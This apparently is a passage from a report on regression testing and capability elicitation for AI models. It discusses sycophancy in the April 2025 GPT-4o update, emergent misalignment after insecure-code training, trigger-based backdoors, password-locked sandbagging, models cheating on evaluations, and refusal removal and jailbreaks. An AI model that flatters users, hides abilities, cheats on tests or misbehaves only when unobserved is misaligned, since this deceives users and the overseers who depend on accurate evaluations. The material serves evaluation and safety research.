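Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to responses. They altered a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from this unsafe copy and weighted each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. It could supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues found so hard to measure, but only to someone with access to the model's weights.

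Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the unsafe copy instead, and need no example of the failure to start. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. When they estimated how often particular word-pieces would appear, and the probability was below one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. They chose test events for which they could verify the estimates, and these events are much simpler than real harms.

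The unsafe copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it seldom produces a main kind of failure in the original, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the copy by sampling only from the original model and shifting computation towards partial responses that seem to be heading for a failure.

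Developers without access to the weights can use a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, to estimate the chance of an extremely long reply, a tester finds the length that one reply in ten exceeds, makes small changes to the prompts that produced those longer replies, and finds the length that one in ten of the new replies exceeds. Five such steps give the length that one reply in 100,000 exceeds. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 runs to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long output.

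The steps require a measure of how close a harmless response came to being harmful. Response length is one such measure, but a refusal to give a recipe may offer nothing to measure. The study also used artificial prompts built from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities they report do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. Developers can still compare two versions by testing both on the same prompts.

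### Where extrapolation fails

All the forecasts assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs after release. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, and the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be nearly identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough, so checking that a suite resembles traffic overall is not enough.

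The test data would not show the problem, since the top ten scores could lie exactly on a straight line. The problem would appear after release, when the highest scores from real conversations landed above that line. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would let a developer notice the problem before a failure occurred.

#### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

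Suppose a model behaves badly only when a conversation contains a particular phrase, which occurs in one conversation in a million. At ten million conversations a day, the failure happens ten times a day, but a suite of 2,000 randomly drawn conversations has only a 0.2% chance of including the phrase. Without the phrase, the probability of the behaviour may be practically zero. The highest scores in the suite then come from unrelated weaknesses. A forecast based on those scores can be accurate about those weaknesses, but it would be the same for a version with the trigger as for one without it.

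Searching for the trigger works only if near misses raise the elicitation probability. If the trigger is a broad category, such as requests in a rare language, related prompts may raise it slightly. If the trigger works like a password, a phrase with one wrong word raises it no more than any other phrase, so the results don't show which phrases are closer to the trigger.

Wu and Hilton give an extreme example: a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed so that finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating hashes as random. This is why they remain interested in estimating probabilities from a model's internal activations, even though that method did worse in their experiments.

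They also consider a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training and misbehaves only after release. In principle, a tester could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might later encounter, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe over that distribution. Their methods are far from that goal because they handle only a single token of output and inputs whose tokens are chosen independently.

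#### Users who look for failures

Real attackers adapt their prompts to a model's responses, so they reach the worst prompts much sooner than random sampling would. Jones and colleagues assume no such adaptation. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 went from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is far too small to check by sampling, but sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings soon produced harmful answers.

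At a failure rate of 1.5 in 1,000, someone who kept asking would need about 670 tries on average to get a failure. A suite that contained only the original wording of the request would show no failure and a very low elicitation probability. In production, these failures would cluster in a few accounts and follow many similar requests, whereas failures from ordinary use would be spread across users.

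#### Long agent tasks

An agent may make hundreds of decisions in one run of a long task. If each of 500 decisions has a one in 100,000 chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a run includes at least one such failure is 0.5%. A suite that tests 2,000 single decisions has a 98% chance of showing no failures, while 2,000 complete runs would produce about ten. The developer can detect the problem by testing whole tasks of realistic length, but each trial costs far more.

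Complete runs do not help with a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, and the estimation methods are weakest there. In importance sampling, a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for every piece of text in it, so small differences between the unsafe copy and the original accumulate. If the ratios typically differ from one by 5%, independently at each step, the weights typically vary by a factor of about five after 1,000 steps and about 7 million after 100,000, so a handful of runs would determine the whole estimate.

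An agent's earlier actions also determine what it sees next. A new version that makes slightly different choices early on can end up in situations the old version never reached, and a suite of single decisions recorded from the old version would not contain those situations.

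## Failures the suite has no test for

More prompts and better forecasts help only with behaviour that some test measures. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, none of its release tests measured sycophancy, so the good results were no evidence about how much the model flattered its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reported on 2 May 2025 that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

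The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal. Reward signals are the scores a developer gives a model's responses in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The new signal added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those scores. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

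OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. These were fixed test sets for skills such as maths and coding, and for personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old version's. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and a version that earned them by flattery would do well on this test.

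The one warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release. Some of them said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good quantitative results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Its account does not include how often testers have had similar concerns about updates that turned out well, so this case alone cannot show how much weight such concerns deserve.

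OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, though it knew about the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its Model Spec discourages the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had become part of the release process.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the same week, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

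OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was a rough measure or the testers' impressions. It promised an optional early-access phase for some releases, and public notes on known limitations even for small updates. The sycophancy tests address the failure that had already happened, but the blocking rule could matter more for the next one, because it lets someone stop a release over a problem that has no score.

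### Why suites favour the past

Developers add tests after failures, so a suite mostly reflects how earlier versions failed and how people used them at the time. OpenAI noted that by April 2025 people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

Developers also train known failures away, which can improve the score without making the model safer in general. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of the suite's 2,000 prompts, a rate of 1%. The developer trains the next version on better answers to those 20 prompts and some rewordings, and the new version fails on only two. It may have learned a general lesson or only how to answer those prompts. To find out, the developer can run both versions on fresh prompts of the same kinds, written after the training. By the formula for comparing two versions, confirming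 a drop from 1% to 0.1% with 80% power takes about 1,050 fresh prompts per version. Once the developer trains on those prompts too, it needs new ones to repeat the test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat on its coding rewards became misaligned on six evaluations, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A regression suite containing only chat prompts would have missed the remaining misalignment.

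A score can improve even if nobody trains on the suite. Suppose a developer tests ten candidate versions on 2,000 prompts, each version with a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, and releases the one with the best score. The average candidate fails on 20 prompts, but the best of the ten will typically fail on about 13. The failure rate appears to have dropped by a third, though all ten are equally safe. The developer can remove this effect by testing the chosen candidate on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

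Finally, test content can leak into training data. Public test sets and discussions of the right answers circulate on the web, and developers train later models on web text. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built their benchmark from established public ones and say they cannot rule out that the questions were already in the training data of the models they tested. They suggest rewording the questions to check whether a good score depends on memorised wording. A private suite reduces this risk, but only if its prompts also stay out of the developer's own training data.

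### A narrow change with distant effects

Developers often choose tests by the subject of the update, so a change to coding leads to more coding tests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed that this can fail badly, because training on one subject can cause misalignment in others. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security hole and no comment or explanation. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

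The retrained GPT-4o also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers for harm. The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Its responses included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

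A typical safety suite could easily miss this misalignment. The retrained models generally still refused openly harmful requests, so a set of such requests might show no worsening. Asking for answers as Python strings raised the misalignment rate in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had shown no misalignment with ordinary questions.

The effect is also hard to predict from the training data. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned in this way when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. A developer who checked only whether the data contained insecure code would have treated the two datasets alike.

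The 20% and 50% figures come from eight selected questions, and Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict harm in practice. Kaplan cites a study of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the misalignment rate only from 0.07% to 0.68%.

Domingues and colleagues published the latest large follow-up in November 2026. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now shows the behaviour in every answer that counts.

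The retrained models also answered the original eight questions. On average, models trained on insecure code scored 0.00, the best possible result, but had shifted by 0.18 towards discrimination. Models trained on a set of misaligned maths answers also scored 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 towards deception. Scores on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but gave much less information about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of retrained models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

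The two newest models changed least, with average shifts of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Newer models may resist the effect, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model changed little because their training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The Gemma model also shifted by 0.425 towards deception, despite its low average. The models' deception rates were between 46% and 70% before the training, so this is a rise of very roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run.

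### Detecting change without naming the failure

A developer who cannot predict what will fail next can still check whether the new version behaves differently from the old one. Methods for doing this vary in how much the tester has to specify beforehand.

The test by Richter and colleagues doesn't need a list of failures, but it does need a behaviour that a program can score, such as toxicity. It works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1, and a small neural network bets on how the two versions' scores will differ in the next batch of prompts, using what it has learned from earlier batches. If the scores come from the same distribution, no betting strategy makes money on average. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the test raises the alarm when the stake reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If every batch multiplied the stake by 1.5, the stake would pass 20 after eight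 batches. To tolerate small changes, the test reduces the stake slightly at each step.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models in stages, saving ten altered copies of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test flagged the least altered copies of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it flagged more heavily altered ones sooner. They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary language tasks, and each group made it more toxic. The copy trained on describing code, spotting stereotypes and altering sentences became more toxic than one deliberately made less likely to refuse.

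Richter and colleagues' test raises an alarm when scores change, whether they improve or get worse. When they compared Llama 3 with a model that translated much better, the test raised the alarm in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. They also warn that the test is not designed to catch highly isolated changes, such as misbehaviour triggered by a secret phrase, and that behaviours like deception are hard to score.

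Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, uses questions about broad tendencies, or dispositions. One set covers whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs, and another covers whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each set has 30 questions in six wordings, and each model version answers all 180 prompts twice. A separate model sorts the answers into categories, and the score is the share in the aligned category. Comparing a version's two rounds of answers shows how much its score varies by chance.

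With this design, Kaplan could detect a drop of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time. For models with more varied answers, the smallest detectable drop was about 6.5 to 11 points. With a set of 35 harmful requests, each asked in one wording, a drop had to reach 11 to 23 points to be detectable.

Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to create changes of known strength. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, its score on the resources questions was only 1.2 points below that of a copy trained on correct answers, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. A developer who tested it only with reasoning on would have passed it, and a customer who turned reasoning off to save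 money would have seen very different behavior. Kaplan recommends testing both settings.

An overall score can also hide this kind of change. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, training on harmful advice lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance, while the score for the resources questions fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose the dispositions for the main experiments partly because their scores had changed in that run. Developers seldom have such a hint about which dispositions to test.

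Kaplan decided in advance which answers count as aligned, so a lower score is meant to indicate a less aligned model. But a drop does not always mean harm. On the resources questions, for example, only a clear refusal of the extra resources counts as aligned, so a model that just hedges more will also score lower. A steady score provides no information about dispositions the questions leave out.

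*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing two model versions that requires only a broad collection of prompts. The method groups the prompts by topic and has both versions answer them freely. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the versions differ. Another model then uses this description to score how well each answer to new prompts fits one version or the other, without knowing which version wrote it. The method keeps a description only if it helps to tell the versions apart, and a statistical correction aims to limit false descriptions to 5% of those kept.

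To check the method, Pope and colleagues used system prompts to give a model one of 36 personality traits, and ran the method four times for each trait. Every run produced at least one description that matched the assigned trait, even though the method's prompts were about other traits. On average, 65% of the topics yielded a match. The changes were strong and pervasive, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find a slight change.

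Researchers edited ten facts in a copy of Llama 3, including one about Tirana, the Albanian capital. A conventional personality test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no difference afterward, but a comparison of free answers found side effects. The edited model often drifted into discussing the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception.

The choice of prompts still affects which differences are found. For a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, 135 topics from a personality test produced no confirmed differences. On prompts about people and other named subjects, an average of ten out of 50 topics produced a confirmed difference, and the changed model's answers were vaguer and less accurate. Even on those prompts, using the descriptions to order a pair of answers gave the right order only 59% of the time, compared with 50%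 for guessing.

Generating and checking all 200 descriptions from the three prompt collections would cost around $18, at about $0.09 each, so developers could afford to do this for every release. But the method compares typical answers and may miss rare failures. It also reports improvements as differences. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on another model's reasoning differed from its base model partly because it rejected harm more consistently. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) recommends similar comparisons before release, but notes that its evaluation cannot show whether real differences went undetected. Developers with access to a model's internals can also search them for differences, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents as a first step that needs rigorous validation.

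Detecting the change might not have been enough to stop the GPT-4o update. The A/B test had already shown that users reacted differently to the new version, and expert testers had noticed a change in its behaviour. OpenAI took the users' reaction as good news. To guard against this, a developer can write down which changes it expects before comparing two versions. Someone with the authority to hold the release then has to decide whether any confirmed change not on the list is harmful.

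### A coverage check for each release

Before accepting a clean result, whoever approves the release can list what is new in this version and check which tests cover each item. A test covers an item only if a failure in that item would worsen the test's score. The table lists the new items and the tests that cover them for a hypothetical update to the chat assistant.

| New in this version | Tests that seem to cover it | What remains untested |
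|---|---|---|
| Tool: it can send email | Harmful requests in chat | Sending messages nobody asked for, or obeying instructions in an incoming email |
| Memory: it recalls earlier conversations | The whole suite, always with an empty memory | Growing agreement with a user over many weeks |
| Task length: it can work for four hours | Tasks of up to ten minutes | Ignoring a restriction late in a long job |
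| User group: schools can now subscribe | Prompts written by adult testers | Responses to children, including personal questions |
| Training reward: user ratings | An A/B test that counts the same ratings | Flattery, and anything else that users like but that harms them |

A test run with the model's memory empty would give the same score even if the memory feature were faulty. The row for training rewards needs a measure that does not depend on the reward, such as whether the model still corrects a user's mistake. The list should also include combinations of changes, because each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own.

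Some entries on the list have to come from watching how people use the product. OpenAI did not release a feature for personal advice, so a list of its own changes would not have included that use. An update can also affect behaviour unrelated to anything on the list, as in emergent misalignment, which is a reason to compare the models' answers broadly as well.

A developer can test the middle column by planting a fault. For example, it can add an instruction to flatter the user to the system prompt, much as Pope and colleagues planted personality traits, and run the suite. If the score does not change, the suite has no working test for flattery. If the score gets worse, the suite can detect flattery of that strength, but a direct instruction may have a much stronger effect than a training change would. To learn how small a change the suite can detect, the developer can train several copies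 on increasing amounts of bad data, as Kaplan did.

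## Whether the test drew out what the model can do

A suite that includes hacking tasks can still understate how well a new version hacks. In tests of dangerous abilities, a high score is the bad result, and a model can get one only with clear instructions, working tools and enough time. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in a given test and what it could do with better prompts or tools, more attempts, more computation or further training.

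*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt that supplies the capability itself, such as one that includes a French dictionary in a translation test, does not count. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt nobody has tried might draw it out.

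### How a fixed harness can hide a rise

The harness, or scaffold, is the program around a model that presents the task, runs the tools the model calls and ends the run. A regression suite keeps the harness fixed so that scores are comparable. But developers chose the harness's prompts and limits while working with earlier models, and a new version may need different ones.

Suppose a developer measures hacking ability on a few hundred tasks, with settings it tuned for the old version. The figures in this table are invented.

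| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with the fixed harness | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Tasks solved with the best settings found for each version | 24% | 45% | +21 points |
| Elicitation gap | 4 points | 25 points | +21 points |

The fixed harness shows no change because the gap grew by as much as the ability did. If S is a version's score, C its score with the best known settings and G the gap, then S = C − G, and

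S_new − S_old = (C_new − C_old) − (G_new − G_old)

A fixed harness therefore measures the change correctly if the gap stays the same size, even if the gap is large. If the gap has grown, adding tasks does not help, because a bigger suite would only measure the misleading zero more precisely. Even the 45% is a lower bound, because somebody may find better settings later. The error can also go in the other direction if the harness suits the new version better than the old one.

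The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured gaps of this kind in hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled human's working time) that the model has an 80% chance of completing. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models from the previous year, the upward trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so tests at the smaller budget understated the difference between old and new models.

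A low token limit can give every version a score of zero. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have made all the models look equally harmless.

The effect of a larger token budget varies a lot between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, all run in one harness. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving, though the test had only 12 problems.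 On the software test SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which would show whether the gap between two versions grows with the budget.

Harness design also affects scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same general-assistant tasks in three harnesses: a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the harness, but the data did not support this. The 28-point gap needs some caution because it leaves out runs spoiled by a software defect (counting those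 as wrong answers reduces it to 14), and because the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two harnesses.

METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found a much smaller effect when it compared its own general-purpose harnesses with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's harness in 50.7% of METR's resamples of the data, which is a tie, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's harness barely changed the result. But METR's preliminary data suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with the simpler of METR's own two harnesses and GPT-5 with the more elaborate one. If that is right, comparing the two models in only one of METR's harnesses would favour one of the models.

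This problem may affect tests of safety behaviour less than tests of ability. Starace cites a study in which Gringras tested six frontier models in four deployment configurations and found that the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same.

### The evaluator's choices

METR's (2024) example guidelines for elicitation aim to estimate the performance people could plausibly get from the model with some later improvement. The evaluator refines the prompts and harness on practice tasks, then scores the model on separate test tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds an appropriate baseline, a pilot study, precautions against data leakage and fixes for egregious failures, and asks researchers to report both what worked and what did not. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training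 compute five to twenty times would have.

Comparing versions also requires equal effort in tuning the harness for each. A developer may have spent months tuning for the old version but only an afternoon for the new one. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. A developer can guard against this by tuning a second harness for the new version, then running both versions in both harnesses. If the new version gains far more than the old one from the second harness, the original comparison missed a rise in capability.

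How far to go with each setting depends partly on whom the developer is worried about. AISI suggests matching the elicitation to the skills, knowledge and resources of different malicious actors.

**Prompt and tools.** A better prompt is the easiest way to draw out more of a model's ability, and an attacker can copy one from the web. The test should include tools such as a command line or internet access if users can connect them, since an agent without a command line will fail many hacking tasks however capable it is. One reason not to add more tools is that a powerful one may complete most of a task by itself, which would make the score weak evidence of the model's own ability.

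McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when it was not. Allowing several attempts with feedback is a fair way to test hacking ability, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it is less fair for testing whether a model can produce a chemical recipe that the attacker cannot check.

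**Token budget.** In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. A run at the 50 million limit cost around $10 on average, so comparing two versions on 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $10,000. To choose a budget, Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attacker would pay. It may still be too low to find the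 hardest task the model can do, so AISI is trying to define the budget beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks.

**Refusals.** A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero, just like a model that cannot write one. If the new version refuses more often, its hacking score can fall while its ability rises, and a jailbreak would then expose the higher ability. Testing both versions with their refusals removed avoids this problem, but the altered models are not exactly the ones users will get.

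**Fine-tuning.** Users can fine-tune a model if the developer offers that service or releases the weights, and so can anyone who steals the weights. Fine-tuning on examples of the task can overcome refusals and bad formatting. But it may also teach the model something new, in which case a better score does not show that the model already had the ability.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They knew how well the model performed with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability each elicitation method recovered without it.

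Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well on these models, most of which had about 7 billion parameters. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject also recovered performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password.

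Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. After training on them, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own real ability. This can mislead regression testers, because the old version's successful answers are the most convenient demonstrations to train the new version on.

When testers had no demonstrations but could recognise a right answer, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability. This depended on the model already getting some answers right. In mathematics, the imitated model was very poor, so training had few correct answers to reward and recovered much less.

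Password-locking became a common way to study deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used it, as did *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), in which one team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B for another team to investigate. Two versions underperformed unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators. The second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three that did not sandbag.

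With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team still got only two of the five right. But training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Some honest models improved as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less for a release decision than it did in the contest, because a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

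The demonstrations had to come from the task being tested. Training the models on other tasks, where they had not underperformed, did not restore the hidden ability, and neither did training them to stop refusing. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that examples from outside the locked subjects were not very effective.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a model with a stronger lock, which changes the model's internal representations as well as its words when the password is missing. The study also uses a simpler method, writing the beginning of the model's response for it, which recovers part of the hidden ability without training or demonstrations.

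These constructed models are useful for rejecting methods, because a method that cannot recover an ability deliberately hidden in a known way deserves little trust on other models. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock may be a simple switch, while a real model's ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. They also warn that the hidden skill may be easier to bring out in their models because they trained those models specifically to perform well on the task. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards.

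Taylor and colleagues add that a model which underperforms for its own reasons, such as recognising the test, could resist training better than theirs did, although its written reasoning might also reveal what it is doing. Fine-tuning can also fail when a model isn't underperforming on purpose. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model may do a task best by a strategy people don't use, so training it to imitate them would make it worse. And once a model is more capable than the people testing it, nobody can write the good demonstrations that worked so well in these experiments.

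### The tested system and the shipped one

Users get a model with a system prompt, perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, some connected tools, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Each of these can make a test result wrong for the product. A new tool can give the model abilities it did not have in the test, and memory can let it continue a job over several sessions. Safeguards reduce what an attacker gets from the model, but its underlying abilities stay the same.

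Safeguards also change from one version to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards adapted to the capabilities of each of the three models in that family. If a developer tests two versions with different filters, or only one of them with filters, the difference in scores combines the effects of changing the model and changing the filters.

The developer needs two comparisons. One removes the safeguards and elicits as much capability as possible, to find out what could happen if the safeguards failed. The other uses the exact configuration that will ship, to find out what users will encounter. The shipped configuration may pass only because of a filter that somebody will learn to avoid, and testing the bare model doesn't show the effect of a tool that the developer connects afterwards.

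Outside evaluators depend on the developer for the means to draw out what a model can do. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. METR based its earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on information from OpenAI about elicitation and what the model could use. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien wants standards for outside access that include deployment configurations.

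Even a test of the exact product goes out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A companion report by METR (2024) suggests a safety margin for such gains, whether they come from the developer or outsiders. A margin estimated on the old version may be too small for the new one. In the invented example, a margin of 4 points would have covered the old version's gap but missed most of the new version's.

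### Signs that a score is too low

Anyone relying on a low score can ask to see a sample of the failed runs, which often show whether the test didn't draw out all that the model can do.

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked wrong | The grader rejects a stray space or line break | Read failed answers and grade them again |
| Empty or unfinished answers | Reasoning used up the token allowance | Raise the allowance and rerun |
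| Refusals among the failures | The test measured willingness | Count refusals separately, then test with refusals removed |
| Questions to a user who is not there | The harness suits chat better than solo work | Tell the model that it is working alone |
| A large gain from a second attempt | The model has the ability but uses it unreliably | Report scores by number of attempts |
| A score still rising at the budget limit | The budget is too small | Raise it until the score levels off |

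Some of these faults are common even among careful testers. METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained newlines or spaces, and GPT-5 often ended its runs in OpenAI's harness by offering further help to a nonexistent user. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a reasoning model limited to 1,536 tokens returned nothing on 36% to 50% of questions in one set of runs, because it was still reasoning when the tokens ran out. With 4,096 tokens, and one retry at 8,192, that share fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%. If a new version reasons for longer than its predecessor, the old limit alone could make it look less capable.

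Two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they can do, and a second attempt can help show the difference. If a model solves a task with probability p, an independent second attempt raises its chance of success by p(1 − p). A model that always solves the same 20% of the tasks and never solves the rest therefore gains nothing, while a model with a 20% chance on every task gains 16 percentage points and would solve about 89% of the tasks within ten attempts.

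METR warns in its guide to autonomy evaluations that dismissing real failures as spurious leads evaluators to overestimate what a model can do. Cheating can also make high scores spurious. METR's time-horizon result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. If two versions cheat at different rates, the rule for scoring cheating can therefore determine which one scores higher. The developer should set that rule, and the rule for excusing failures, before the comparison, and have someone apply both without knowing which version produced each run.

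## Whether the model recognised the test

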